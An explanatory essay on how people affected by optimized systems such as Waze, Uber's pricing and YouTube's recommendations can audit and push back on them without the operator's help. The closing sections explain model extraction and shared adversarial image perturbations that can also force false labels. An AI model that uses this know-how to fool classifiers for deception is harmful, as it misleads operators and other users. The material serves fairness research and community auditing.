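# How people can limit the harms of optimized systems without the operator's cooperation

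## What does it mean to protect oneself from an optimized system without its operator?

Leonia, New Jersey, is a small town about two and a half miles from the George Washington Bridge into New York. About 4,000 cars used to enter it at rush hour. After navigation apps such as Waze began steering drivers off the highway and onto its side streets, the mayor put the figure at 12,000 on days when the bridge jammed, according to Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *New Jersey Town Restricts Streets From Commuters To Stop Waze Traffic Nightmare* (2018). One resident sometimes needed ten or fifteen minutes to get out of the driveway.

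Waze is an optimized system, meaning a service in which software and managers continually adjust decisions to raise a measure that the operator has chosen. The operator is the organisation that runs the system, in this case Google, which bought Waze in 2013. Ranking feeds, pay algorithms, hiring filters and rent-setting software are optimized systems too. An affected party is anyone who bears the effects, whether a driver, a worker, a job applicant or a whole town. A non-user is an affected party who has no account or contract with the operator, such as a Leonia resident who never installed Waze. The queue outside that resident's driveway is an externality, a harm that the system imposes on others and that its operator does not bear.

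The word "continually" matters in that definition, as the computer scientists Seda Gürses and Rebekah Overdorf explained in *Optimizing the Crisis* (2019), a Phenomenal World interview about their work. A boxed copy of Microsoft Word stayed the same after it was bought, whereas Google Docs measures every interaction, and its makers use the measurements to decide what to change next. Because such a service keeps changing in response to what people do, people outside the company, including those who are not its customers, have some influence over it.

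The share of Leonia's traffic that the apps caused is less certain than the mayor's figures suggest. The town closed 60 side streets to most outsiders at peak hours in January 2018, and the state sued. In 2020 the state's transport commissioner rejected a later version of the closures, partly because traffic counts did not show that the congestion came from drivers leaving the highways to cut through to the bridge. The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, upheld that decision in *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (2022), but the judges deferred to the agency's expertise and did not reassess the counts. The town's and the state's figures conflicted, and Waze had the best record of which drivers its software had sent down which street.

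### Why an operator may leave a harm in place

The simplest remedy would be for the operator to fix the problem. Most research on algorithmic fairness assumes the operator will do this, since its methods are designed for operators to apply to their own algorithms. *POTs* (Kulynych, Overdorf and colleagues, 2018) gives several reasons to doubt that they will.

An operator can mean well and still misjudge what people need. Kulynych and colleagues imagine predictive-policing software that decides where to send patrols and is tuned so that every district has the same rate of needless dispatches. The software meets a respectable definition of fairness, but police may still be sent to minorities far too often. More data won't necessarily help, because data tend to record whatever is easy to capture, as Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues point out in *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions*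 (2018).

Non-users are in a worse position because the operator may have no way of hearing from them. Overdorf and colleagues note that Waze had no explicit channel for people who are affected by its routes but don't use the app. A home-rental platform could treat all its guests fairly and still disrupt the housing market for neighbours who have never booked a room. Phenomenal World compares such people to someone who lives under a flight path, has never bought a plane ticket, and calls the airline to complain about the noise.

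An operator may also lack the capacity to fix a harm. Kulynych and colleagues doubt that Waze would have the resources to account for the peculiarities of every street even if it knew them all, and no single company controls what happens when several routing apps send drivers down the same shortcut. Niantic, the company behind the phone game Pokémon Go, struggled to correct maps that put fewer creatures in rural and majority-Black neighbourhoods.

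Traffic app operators' claim that they can't help looks weaker now than it did in 2018. Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026) reports that Google's researchers used Google Maps to reroute a small portion of drivers in ten US cities. Koumpouras (2026), in *Google*, puts the share at 2% of drivers and says congestion fell for everyone. A company that can do this can probably also reduce traffic on a side street. It may not choose to, because smoother traffic across a city benefits the app's own users, while a quiet street in Leonia mostly benefits the people who live there.

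Sometimes an operator profits from the harm its system causes. Overdorf and colleagues describe Uber as matching riders to drivers to raise profit and hold down drivers' pay, so a fairness fix that divides the work evenly would only spread the low pay evenly. Overdorf told Phenomenal World that companies are very likely to have an incentive to appear fair, and much less likely to be fair.

A system can also be harmful because it does exactly what its makers intended. Face-recognition surveillance that works equally well on every skin colour still reduces the whole population's privacy.

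*Rethinking Optimization* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2025) attributes externalities to ignorance, error and short-term interest, and proposes a remedy that relies on the operator instead of distrusting it. The operator would identify everyone it has overlooked, estimate the harm to them, and add that harm, multiplied by a weight, to the quantity it is trying to minimise. In one everyday example, a firm assigns staff time slots at the water cooler to cut waiting, forgetting that people go there to talk. The staff count as outsiders, even though they work in the building, because nobody included their goals in the calculation.

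This is good advice for an operator that didn't know about the harm, but it does little about one that did, because the operator chooses the weight and can make it as small as it likes. Nokhiz and colleagues also add taxes, subsidies and legal limits at a separate regulatory level, but someone other than the operator has to impose those.

### Putting a number on it

Kulynych and colleagues turned the argument into a measure by giving the operator every benefit of the doubt. Here θ denotes the system's settings, and U(θ) is the value the operator extracts at those settings. B(θ) is the benefit that people and their surroundings get, and B̂(θ) is the operator's own version of that benefit, which may be wrong.

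Now imagine an operator that cares about both U and B̂. It considers only settings at which neither can rise without the other falling (economists call these Pareto-optimal), and among them it takes the one with the highest B̂. Call that choice θ∗. Let the same generous operator start over with the true B in place of B̂, and call its new choice θ°. The externality is then

ΔB = B(θ∗) − B(θ°)

This is the benefit people get when the operator works from its own version of social benefit, minus the benefit they would get if it worked from the true one. The true B measures both benefits, and a negative result is a harm.

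Suppose a routing app can use every street, avoid the streets near schools, or keep to main roads. Drivers gain 10, 8 and 5 points respectively, and residents lose 7, 1 and 0. An operator that counts only drivers will use every street and record a benefit of 10, but the true benefit is 10 − 7 = 3. If it counted everyone, it would avoid the streets near schools, for a true benefit of 8 − 1 = 7. ΔB compares the true benefits, not the operator's figure of 10, so it is 3 − 7 = −4.

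Kulynych and colleagues estimate that, for smooth functions with a single peak, the harm grows roughly with the square of the operator's error, so large misjudgements do disproportionately more harm than small ones. This is a theoretical approximation, not a measurement of any real service.

The measure also misses harms that even the best version of the system would cause, because it compares the system with that version, not with a world that never had the system. If the operator of the surveillance cameras had perfect knowledge of B, ΔB would be zero, but everyone would still have lost their privacy. Kulynych and colleagues recognise this kind of harm in their prose, though not in their formula.

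### Pushing on the inputs

"POTs: Protective Optimization Technologies" proposes tools, called POTs, that affected parties can use from outside a system to reduce, shift or expose its harms. The people who suffer an externality know how it harms them better than the operator can, and they can use a POT even if the operator doesn't care.

People can influence an optimized system without its operator's help because the system depends on much that the operator doesn't control. In Kulynych and colleagues' example, Uber relies on what riders and drivers do in its app. It also takes data from third parties, such as Google's maps, tracking cookies on other websites, and towns that hope ride-hailing will save them money on buses. Finally, it responds to markets and regulation, which set the terms for fares and wages. People can intervene in all three places. Drivers have switched off their apps together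 so that the software registers a shortage and raises the fare. A mayor can change the streets that the maps describe. A change in the law can set minimum pay.

Ideally, a POT eliminates the harm or, failing that, reduces it. If it can do neither, it may move the harm to where it does less damage, or expose it. Kulynych and colleagues argue that operators can contribute to this exposure, because a company that hurries to block a POT reveals its power over the environment and its wish to keep that power. The argument seems right in some cases and too hasty in others, because blocking a POT can also help users. Buffalo Toronto Public Media reports that a resident of Takoma Park, Maryland, faked car accidents to confuse Waze, and filtering out such false reports also helps drivers.

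Few of the tactics were new. Kulynych and colleagues gathered up things that people already did, among them doctors who changed the codes on insurance claims to get treatment paid for, and Instacart shoppers who asked customers to tip 22 cents in the app and the rest in cash at the door. What they added was a way to calculate the push. It takes the form of one optimization problem with another nested inside:

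minimise over x′: { C(x → x′), −Bₚₒₜ(θ∗ₜ₊₁) }

subject to: θ∗ₜ₊₁ = arg max over θₜ₊₁ of U(x′, θₜ₊₁)

The lower line describes the operator's choice of settings. Here x′ is the list of inputs the system receives after people have intervened, and U(x′, θₜ₊₁) is the value the operator gets from those inputs at settings θₜ₊₁. The subscript t marks a step in time, and t+1 is the step after the intervention. "Arg max" means the settings at which U is highest, and the asterisk marks those settings as the operator's choice. The line is thus a prediction that the operator will re-optimize for its own benefit, whatever inputs people give the system.

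The upper line is the affected parties' minimisation problem. The list x contains the inputs the system would have received if nobody had intervened, and each entry can come from a different source, such as a driver's phone or the speed limit on a street. C(x → x′) is the cost of changing x into the new list x′, in money, effort or nuisance. Bₚₒₜ is social benefit as the people using the POT count it, which needn't match the operator's B̂. It has a minus sign because minimising −Bₚₒₜ maximises Bₚₒₜ. The affected parties therefore look for the changes that most improve their own situation at the lowest cost, knowing that the operator will adjust.

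More effective protection usually costs more, so in practice people either decide how much protection they need and minimize the cost, or set a budget and get the most protection they can within it. A town can look for the least costly set of streets to slow down so that the highway remains the faster route. A group of borrowers who can take out and repay only so many loans can look for the ones that would do most to correct a bank's scoring model.

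The nested line assumes that people know roughly what the operator is maximising. For Waze, Kulynych and colleagues suppose that it sends drivers by the quickest route, which is a fair guess. The line also assumes that the operator responds by running the same optimization again. The operator might instead discard inputs that look suspicious, change its goal, or take legal action, and a model with one round of moves doesn't cover those responses.

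The formula suits technical methods best, but there are other kinds. The Common Ground Workshop's *Taxonomy of Collective Action in Algorithmic Systems* (2026) sorts responses by whether people want to make a harm visible, keep their data out, change how the system behaves, or get a better decision from it. One person with the right software can alter a photograph before posting it, or reword a CV to get past a hiring filter. Other methods need many people. Declining badly paid orders might change something if a few thousand couriers do it, but not if only one does. *Test-Time Collective Action* (Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager, 2026) combines software with group effort. A group pools its queries to an image classifier, builds an imitation of it, and uses the imitation to work out small changes that help the real one label members' pictures correctly. The legal routes are data rights, regulators,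 local ordinances and lawsuits. Technology may not be the hard part, since the most successful efforts Gürses had seen by 2019 relied on ordinary organisers, with Uber drivers and Deliveroo riders meeting face to face.

### What counts as acting without the operator

A useful test of "without cooperation" is whether the operator was free to refuse. The phrase can't mean that the operator does nothing, because an operator nearly always does something in response, and the two-level formula depends on that response.

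Google ran its rerouting experiment voluntarily and could choose to stop. Twitter is a harder case. The Common Ground Workshop recounts how users noticed bias in Twitter's image-cropping software in 2020, shared their evidence and kept up the pressure until the company dropped the algorithm. The users needed nobody's permission to investigate or campaign publicly. But Twitter acted out of embarrassment, not under an order, so its fix was also voluntary and the company could reverse it.

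When a statute, regulator or court forces an operator to change its system, the change counts as happening without the operator's cooperation, even though its own engineers do the work. France has tried this with routing apps. A 2021 law and a 2022 decree let local authorities classify roads as secondary and tell navigation services to avoid sending heavy traffic down them. In May 2023, Potier's written question to the government, *Circulation routière sur les territoires et assistants de navigation*, reported that local officials still saw large numbers of lorries on streets near schools and clinics. The decree's wording may be partly responsible, since it requires services only to "endeavour" to propose better routes. In its reply that October, the government also conceded that parts of the system were unfinished, including the portal where local authorities were to enter their roads.

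Governments can compel operators to share information as well as to change their behaviour. The French government's *Decree No 2025-1224* (2025) requires navigation services to give transport authorities anonymised trip data on request, including position, speed and time, and lets the services claim back the cost of anonymising it. Its stated aim is to promote alternatives to the private car rather than to police shortcuts, but similar records might have settled the argument in Leonia.

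Leonia falls between the two categories. The mayor said that Waze and Google Maps could remove the town's streets from their routes only if those streets were legally restricted, so the town restricted them. Its order applied to drivers rather than to Waze, but it changed one of the inputs to Waze's software, and Waze publicly applauded. However, the town lacked the authority to impose the first closures. The court in *Rosa v. Borough of Leonia* voided them because they affected a state road and the state transport department had not approved them (Bariso, 2018).

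### Doubts about the algebra

Kulynych and colleagues are uneasy about their own method because a function such as B reduces every human need to one number and leaves out who has power over whom. They cite the economist Amartya Sen's objections to this kind of reasoning, including that it maximises total welfare regardless of who gets it. They also admit that they struggled to express POTs in such terms, because once the operator's utility counts, any tool that lowers it becomes hard to justify.

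The lending example troubled them most. A tool that gets poorer applicants accepted looks like a gain if a loan is a benefit. But lenders often gladly accept risky borrowers at higher interest rates, and Gürses told Phenomenal World that such lending ended in mass dispossession in the last financial crisis. Gürses thought it was hard to say whether anyone wants easier entry into that system.

Gürses also said that more optimization can't really improve optimization systems, which is awkward for a field whose central formula is an optimization problem. If the conflict can be resolved, it is by claiming less for POTs. Gürses called them "a bit conservative" because they assume that the system stays, and described them as necessary but not sufficient.

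Somebody also has to decide whose benefit Bₚₒₜ includes. Jacqueline Rosa, the lawyer who sued Leonia, complained that its closures pushed cars into neighbouring towns. A Bₚₒₜ that counts only Leonia's streets leaves out the interests of those towns, much as Waze had left out Leonia's.

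## How can affected people find out what a system is doing to them?

People need to know what a system does before they can push back against it, but most see only their own small part of it. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union complained to the US employment regulator that Facebook let employers show adverts for jobs such as roofing and driving only to men. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) recounts that it was hard to find people who could bring the complaint, because someone who never sees an advert has no reason to suspect that it exists.

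The harm in such a case is a pattern across many decisions, so one unanswered application or one badly paid trip proves very little. The operator is usually the only party with all the records. Outsiders therefore have to gather evidence of the pattern through an external audit, which is a test of a system that doesn't depend on the operator's permission. Some audits pool records that affected people already have or can request. Others copy what appears on volunteers' screens or use test accounts to see how the system responds.

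### Why pooling helps

Suppose a ride-hailing driver earns £18.52 an hour on average, and a new pricing scheme cuts that to £17.07, a loss of £1.45. (Both averages come from a study of Uber drivers, described below. The other numbers here are invented.) The driver's hourly pay also varies from week to week, with a standard deviation of £5, so about two weeks in three fall within £5 of the average.

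The driver compares the four weeks before the change with the four weeks after it. The typical chance error in that comparison is

5 × √(2/4) ≈ £3.54

This error is more than twice the size of the cut, so the driver can't tell the cut from ordinary luck. Even with a full year of data on each side of the cut, the error is still about £0.98, and statisticians usually want an effect to be about twice its error before they rule out chance.

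If 300 drivers pool their four-week comparisons, the error in their average shrinks by a factor of the square root of 300, to about £0.20, which is a seventh of the cut.

The calculation assumes that each driver's pay varies independently of the others'. But a quiet month across the whole city lowers everyone's pay at once, so pooling can show that pay fell but not why. Adding more drivers doesn't average out these shared swings. If they typically moved the comparison by £1, the error would stay at £1 or more however many drivers joined.

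### What Uber's own records revealed

Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) used this approach on a large scale in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*. Uber used to take a fixed share of each fare in the UK, most recently 25%. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, under which the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary separately from trip to trip. Drivers could no longer see what the passenger had paid, and Uber barred them from asking.

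Researchers at Oxford worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers use their legal right to a copy of their data. Together they gathered records of more than 1.5 million trips by 258 UK drivers between 2016 and 2024. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver, with no number to identify each trip, so the team had to match fares to payments by their timestamps.

Uber had said that its cut remained stable, and the average did stay at 25%. But the median rose to 29%, and on some trips Uber kept more than half the fare. Uber lost money on other trips, which kept the average down. It also tended to take a larger share of more expensive fares. As a result, the amount Uber kept per hour of driving, after paying the driver, rose by 38%, from £8.47 between 2020 and early 2022 to £11.70 after the change.

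The definition of working time mattered as much as the data. Uber counts time from when a driver sets off to collect a passenger, which gives average pay of £29.46 an hour for 2020 to 2024. Including the time drivers spend waiting for a job, as an employment tribunal had done, lowers the average to £15.98, before fuel, insurance and maintenance. One driver called the line on the graph that used the tribunal's definition "the real line".

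The researchers had records for 114 drivers covering the year before dynamic pricing and the year after it. Their average pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07 an hour; 93 earned less and 21 earned more. Following the same people mattered because drivers who joined after the change earned more, and including them would have hidden part of the fall.

This doesn't prove that dynamic pricing caused the fall. Drivers also complained that Uber had recruited thousands of new drivers, which would mean longer waits and lower hourly pay under any pricing scheme. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these causes. They can attribute the variable cut to dynamic pricing, because it is part of how the scheme works. A stronger test would compare cities that had already switched with cities that hadn't. The change reached London first and the rest of the UK by the summer, but Uber didn't announce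 the exact date for each region.

The sample also has weaknesses. The 258 drivers are a tiny share of the UK's roughly 100,000, and people with a grievance may be more likely to volunteer. The drivers were also younger, with 58% under 40 compared with 32% of London's licensed private-hire drivers. This sample is better for tracking what happened to the same drivers over time than for estimating what all drivers earn.

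### From pay records to a law in Colorado

In *FairFare*, Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025) describe a tool they built with a Colorado drivers' union to give it pay data for a political campaign. The union had backed a transparency bill in 2023, and some organisers thought the bill failed because legislators trusted company lobbyists, who could quote internal figures.

The researchers first thought of putting a code in each car that passengers could scan to report what they had paid. Drivers rejected this immediately because a passenger's complaint could lead Uber to deactivate a driver's account, which amounts to dismissal. In the final version, drivers log in through Argyle, a payroll-data company that retrieves both the fare and the driver's pay. The researchers checked Argyle's figures by taking rides with a team member who drove for Uber.

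The union recruited 45 drivers, who contributed data on 76,625 trips. Uber's average cut was 30%. That figure isn't directly comparable with the British one. Calacci and colleagues removed trips on which Uber lost money, which raises the average, while Binns and colleagues kept them.

The data also showed that drivers had overestimated Uber's share of their fares. In a survey, they guessed that Uber kept 55% and said 21% would be fair, but the real figure for those drivers was 33%. The lower figure was awkward for a campaign, and Calacci and colleagues found that averages were often less useful to organisers than extreme cases, such as trips on which Uber had taken 80% or more.

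A Colorado law signed in June 2024 has required ride-hailing companies since February 2025 to show, on a single screen after each trip, what the passenger paid and what the driver received. The law sets no limit on the company's share. The organisers believed that FairFare had strengthened their position in the negotiations, but Calacci and colleagues couldn't trace any particular wording in the law to their data. They based their evaluation on a 45-minute interview with two organisers, who may have been reluctant to criticise a team they hoped to keep working with.

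The link between the evidence and the remedy still seems plausible, partly because disclosure was a modest remedy. To argue for it, the union needed to show that drivers couldn't see Uber's cut and that the cut varied a lot, but not what had caused anyone's pay to fall.

### Recording what appears on the screen

People can't always get useful records from an operator, and a file of past transactions may omit the adverts or videos they were shown. Volunteers can instead add a small program, called a browser extension, to their web browser. It copies what a site shows them and sends the copies to researchers, who can compare what different people see.

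This kind of data donation captures the experience of real users, with their history on the site. But a browser extension usually misses what people see in a phone app, and volunteers may differ from other users. Operators can also object. New York University's Ad Observatory used an extension to collect the political adverts that Facebook showed to volunteers. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, citing its users' privacy.

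### Test accounts that differ in one trait

Real users differ in many ways, so it is hard to know which difference a system responded to. Researchers can choose the difference by using test accounts. *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers sent similar CVs to recruiting software under different names. The software greatly disfavoured names associated with Black men.

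Escher and colleagues used the method to investigate a worry they had heard from parents in Bishkek, Kyrgyzstan, that YouTube was steering their children away from Kyrgyz and towards Russian. In earlier fieldwork with 15 families, researchers had watched children view 74 videos, 70 of them in Russian. But the children might have preferred Russian videos, so the count alone couldn't show that YouTube was steering them. When one family blocked popular Russian bloggers, the children switched almost entirely to English videos.

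The team wrote programs that used YouTube as a person would, each starting with a clean browser on a computer in Kyrgyzstan. Some watched ten children's videos in Kyrgyz and others watched ten in Russian. Two more groups watched videos for adults, one in each language. Every program then browsed for eight steps and recorded the top six recommendations at each step. The team ran 41 to 47 trials of each kind. No public software could transcribe spoken Kyrgyz, so university students labelled by hand the languages of 10,741 different videos across all the experiments.

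Accounts that had watched Kyrgyz videos for adults kept getting mostly Kyrgyz recommendations, and accounts that had watched Russian children's videos kept getting mostly Russian ones. Accounts that had watched Kyrgyz children's videos also got more Kyrgyz recommendations than any other kind at first, but by the eighth step YouTube was recommending more English videos and more wordless videos to them than Kyrgyz ones. This supports the parents' fear that YouTube crowds out Kyrgyz, but it is weaker evidence that Russian replaces it.

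The evidence about Russian is stronger for searches. When the programs searched for terms that look the same in both languages, such as "Minecraft", the odds of getting a Russian video were nearly five times the odds of getting a Kyrgyz one. Location made little difference. New accounts in Kochkor, a village where people rarely speak Russian, received about the same mix on the homepage as new accounts in Bishkek.

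The audit also found that if a program watched Kyrgyz videos for adults before the "child" took over the same device, Kyrgyz remained the most common language through all eight steps. Families can use this remedy straight away by sharing a phone or tablet instead of giving each child one.

Because the researchers decided what each account watched, they can attribute the difference in recommendations to viewing history. They can't tell which feature of the history caused it, because the children's and adults' playlists may also have differed in popularity or genre. Escher and colleagues leave the mechanism open, but they doubt that YouTube is short of suitable videos, because two channels alone offer more than 1,300 hours of children's programmes in Kyrgyz. The test accounts also can't show how much the recommendations change the way real children speak, because the programs, unlike children,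 chose their next video at random.

### Letting affected people choose the question

The Kyrgyz study was also a community audit, meaning that the people affected helped decide what to test. Their input helps researchers interpret the results. When Escher and colleagues repeated the experiment in Algeria, they expected YouTube to promote French, but the most common recommendations were recitations from the Quran. The team couldn't interpret this result without knowing what Algerians worried about. In the Uber study, 15 drivers attended a workshop and helped choose what the researchers measured, including drivers' unpaid waiting time.

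A community can also audit a system without a research team. The Common Ground Workshop calls this everyday auditing, and gives the example of Twitter users who exposed bias in the site's image cropping. People also form theories about a system from their own experience, as LGBTQ+ creators on TikTok have about how its feed treats their identity. Such theories are a good source of questions, but they need testing, as the Colorado drivers' guess of 55% shows.

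### Bans, secrets and anti-hacking law

Many operators forbid fake accounts and automated copying in their terms of service. American researchers' main fear was that breaking those terms might also be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a case brought by academics who wanted to use fake profiles to test job sites for discrimination, a federal judge held that breaking a website's terms is not in itself a crime under the Act. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), but it left open whether a contract alone could put part of a computer off limits.

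These rulings reduce the risk of prosecution, but an operator can still close accounts or sue for breach of contract. The people who supply the data often have more to lose than the researchers. A driver whose account Uber closes, for example, loses a source of income. FairFare stores names separately from trips for this reason, but a company could still seek a court order to learn who took part. Organisers told Calacci and colleagues that some drivers remained wary despite repeated reassurance.

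Trade secrecy is a further obstacle. Katyal argues that it shields many algorithms from scrutiny, and notes that courts have often refused to let criminal defendants see the source code of software that produced the evidence against them. An external audit partly avoids this problem because it examines a system's results rather than its code. But the operator still controls what the records contain. Uber's files stopped showing what passengers had paid from February 2022 until dynamic pricing began, so the Oxford team couldn't calculate Uber's cut for the year just before that change.

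Operators have also withdrawn access they once offered freely. Twitter, now X, ended its free data service for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking posts, the following year. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) points out that losing this access makes it harder to check whether new protections for teenagers on these platforms work.

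### Researcher access in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act legally requires some of this access. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that reach about 45 million people a month in the EU, a tenth of the population. The European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the services covered by these rules in August 2026, and it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

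Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two ways to request a company's data. Under paragraph 12, they apply directly to the company for data that is already public, such as posts. Under paragraph 4, they apply to a national regulator for data that the company keeps to itself. If the regulator approves the researchers and their project, it requests the data from the company on their behalf. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, handles most large platforms because their EU headquarters are in Ireland.

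Researchers must meet demanding conditions to get non-public data. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. They must also study a "systemic risk" in the EU (such as harm to minors or to elections), show that they need the data they request, and publish their results free of charge.

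The European Commission reported that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. They had approved none by mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. In DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), researchers who asked for TikTok data describe waiting about 80 working days before the Irish regulator turned them down on five of the seven criteria. Among other things, the regulator found that they hadn't said enough about their independence from commercial interests or justified the data and time periods they wanted.

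The route to public data has produced more, though results vary by company. Snurblog, where Bruns published those notes, cites a tracker to which researchers report their own applications. X had rejected about three quarters of the applications made to it, while TikTok had approved about the same share of its own. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly over researcher access. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) explains that the Commission's full reasoning became public only because a US House committee posted the document on X. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the Commission found that X had set restrictive eligibility rules, delayed its reviews and blocked independent collection. The Commission also concluded that a platform can't use its terms of service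 to ban qualified researchers from scraping (automatically copying public pages). This gives European researchers a protection that the American rulings don't provide.

Article 40 is still of limited use to most affected people. A drivers' union or a town council can't become a vetted researcher, so it would need an academic partner. Article 40 also covers only the largest platforms and search engines, so most pay algorithms, hiring filters and rent-setting programs fall outside it.

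For the services it does cover, the most valuable records may be from operators' own experiments. Bruns reports that researchers have asked for data from A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions of a feature to different groups of users and compares the results. If the company assigns users to groups at random, outside events such as a recession affect the groups alike, so any lasting difference between them comes from the feature. The Uber drivers' data on 1.5 million trips did not include such a comparison.

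## Can people protect themselves at the moment of use, without changing the model?

People who have worked out how a system treats them can sometimes protect themselves by changing what goes into it or what comes out, without changing the system itself. A photographer whose pictures a website keeps mislabelling can alter each one slightly before uploading it. Someone whose social media feed is full of political abuse can install software that moves the abuse further down the page.

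Both methods work on the model that is running today. Steering a model through its training data has no effect until the operator next retrains it, and outsiders rarely know when that will be.

### Finding a change that would flip the decision

Applicants rejected by a system usually want to know what would have gotten them accepted. Researchers call such advice "algorithmic recourse." According to the Common Ground Workshop, it typically comes from a counterfactual explanation, which describes a slightly different applicant whom the system would have accepted.

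Let x stand for the facts about the applicant and f for the system's decision rule. Recourse is then the solution to a small optimization problem:

minimise over x′: cost(x → x′)

subject to: f(x′) = accept, where x′ is a state the applicant can actually reach

The second line rules out useless advice, such as becoming ten years younger.

Good advice on how to change a system's decision has to account for how changing one input affects the others. Suppose a lender gives applicants one point for each £1,000 of income and five for each year in their current job, takes off two for each £1,000 of debt, and lends to anyone who scores at least 40. An applicant who earns £30,000, has spent two years in the job and owes £3,000 scores 30 + 10 − 6 = 34. Paying off the debt raises the score to 40, which is enough to get the loan. Moving to a job that pays £36,000 adds six points for income but loses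 ten by resetting the years in the job to zero, so the score falls to 36 + 0 − 6 = 30.

A loan applicant could work out how to get a different decision only by knowing the lender's formula, so recourse usually depends on an explanation from the operator. A refusal reveals almost nothing about the rule behind it. Trial and error is also slow, because every test is a real loan application and may appear on the applicant's credit record.

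Without an explanation of how a system works, people rely on hearsay. The Common Ground Workshop gives the example of job seekers who follow advice on making their CVs "ATS-friendly", meaning suited to the applicant tracking systems that employers use to sort applications. Some of this advice may well be right, but applicants can seldom check it because rejections don't include a score.

Even accurate advice can become outdated. If the lender raises its pass mark to 45 while the applicant is saving £3,000, the repayment will no longer be enough to get the loan. Recourse also leaves the work to the applicant, even when the rule should change.

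### Building a copy of the classifier

If an operator won't explain its rule, people can try to infer it from the system's answers. They send the system many inputs, record what comes back, and train a second model to give the same answers. Computer scientists call this model extraction. The Common Ground Workshop knew of no documented case of a community using it, but Bhange and colleagues have tested it in the laboratory as part of test-time collective action. ("Test time" is the machine-learning term for the moment when a finished model receives new inputs.)

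A hypothetical photo-sharing site tags every upload automatically and uses the tags in its search and recommendations. The tagging works well for most people, but it makes far more mistakes on some users' photos, so fewer people find those photos. The affected users want the site to tag their photos as accurately as other people's, without breaking the search for everyone else.

The group starts with a collection of public images. Each member sends some of them to the site, up to the site's query limit, and the site returns a probability for every possible tag. Members pool these answers and train five models to reproduce them, including any mistakes. They average the five because a single copy can be erratic.

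The group needs a copy because the site doesn't reveal how each pixel affects its answer. The members can calculate this for their own copy, and then look for a perturbation (a small, calculated change to the image) that pushes the copy towards the right tag. For each badly served class of image, y, they solve

δ∗ = arg min over δ of the average of CE(f̂(x + δ), y)

subject to: no pixel changes by more than ε

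Here x is an image, δ is the pattern added to it, and f̂ is the averaged copy. CE, or cross-entropy, is a penalty that shrinks as the copy gives the right tag a higher probability. The limit ε, which keeps the pattern faint, was 0.031 for the ordinary pictures (about 3% of the range from black to white) and 0.12 for faces, where the pattern is more likely to show.

The same pattern works for every picture in a class. If a site often fails to recognise beavers, anyone with a photo of one can add the beaver pattern before uploading it to help the site recognise it. They have to know already what the photo shows, but most people can easily recognise a beaver.

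### What the shared correction achieved

Bhange and colleagues tested the method on three standard image datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain colour pictures, 32 pixels square, in 10 and 100 categories. FairFace contains 108,501 photographs of faces, which the classifier sorted into men and women. The badly served groups were the worst-performing tenth. In some runs these were the groups that the classifier already performed worst on, and in others the researchers caused the poor performance by removing most of a group's examples from the training data.

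Accuracy for these groups rose in most settings, even with the smallest pool, 500 queries. It also rose when the group's copy was much smaller than the site's model, so members don't need to know what kind of model the site runs or have computers as powerful as the site's.

The researchers measured fairness with the smallest pool that raised accuracy for the badly served groups to 75%. Worst-off groups that started with 30% to 40% accuracy typically ended above 40%, and in several CIFAR-10 settings the worst-off group reached 85% or more. In most settings, the gap between groups in how often the classifier recognised people who qualified for the favourable label also narrowed. Bhange and colleagues note that these gains follow partly from the design, because members apply each pattern only to pictures that really belong to its class.

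The face results are less convincing than they look, because the patterns mostly override the classifier instead of helping it classify faces more accurately. A pattern designed to produce one gender label produced it for nearly all the people it was meant for, but also for 65% to 85% of the people the label didn't fit. The method has a similar but weaker effect on ordinary pictures. When the researchers added a CIFAR-10 pattern to a blank white square, the classifier became more likely to label the square as the pattern's class.

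This may not matter to someone who only wants the right tag, but it would matter to the site, because anyone could use the same pattern to get a wrong tag. On the two CIFAR collections, the patterns were much better at correcting labels than at falsifying them.

### When pooling pays

Alternatively, each person can work alone, changing a few pixels at a time and checking the site's answer until it is right. Bhange and colleagues compared the two approaches on 1,000 CIFAR-100 pictures, treating each picture as belonging to one affected user.

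| Query limit per person | Accuracy, each acting alone | Accuracy, shared correction | Total queries, 1,000 people alone | Total queries, group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.1% | 57.1% | 91,817 | 500 |
| 700 | 64.0% | 68.9% | 574,971 | 1,869 |
| 2,500 | 82.2% | 82.3% | 1,508,935 | 14,293 |
| 8,000 | 97.9% | 83.0% | 2,303,648 | 22,000 |

With a limit of 700 queries each, people acting alone used about 308 times as many queries in total as the group did. With a limit of 2,500, where accuracy was close to the best the group could reach, they used about 105 times as many.

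These ratios compare the group with a thousand people working separately. One person with one picture used about 575 queries on average at the 700 limit, fewer than the group's 1,869. Pooling saves queries because the group makes its queries once and everyone reuses the result, including people who contributed nothing and people who run into the same problem later.

A small group can be enough to make this worthwhile. Five members who each use 100 queries can pool 500, which gives them better accuracy than people acting alone under the same limit. At the 2,500 limit, about ten members have to share the work for each to use fewer queries than the average person acting alone. These numbers depend on the solo method. Against a more efficient one, with a limit of 500 queries each, the group needed 37 members to do better.

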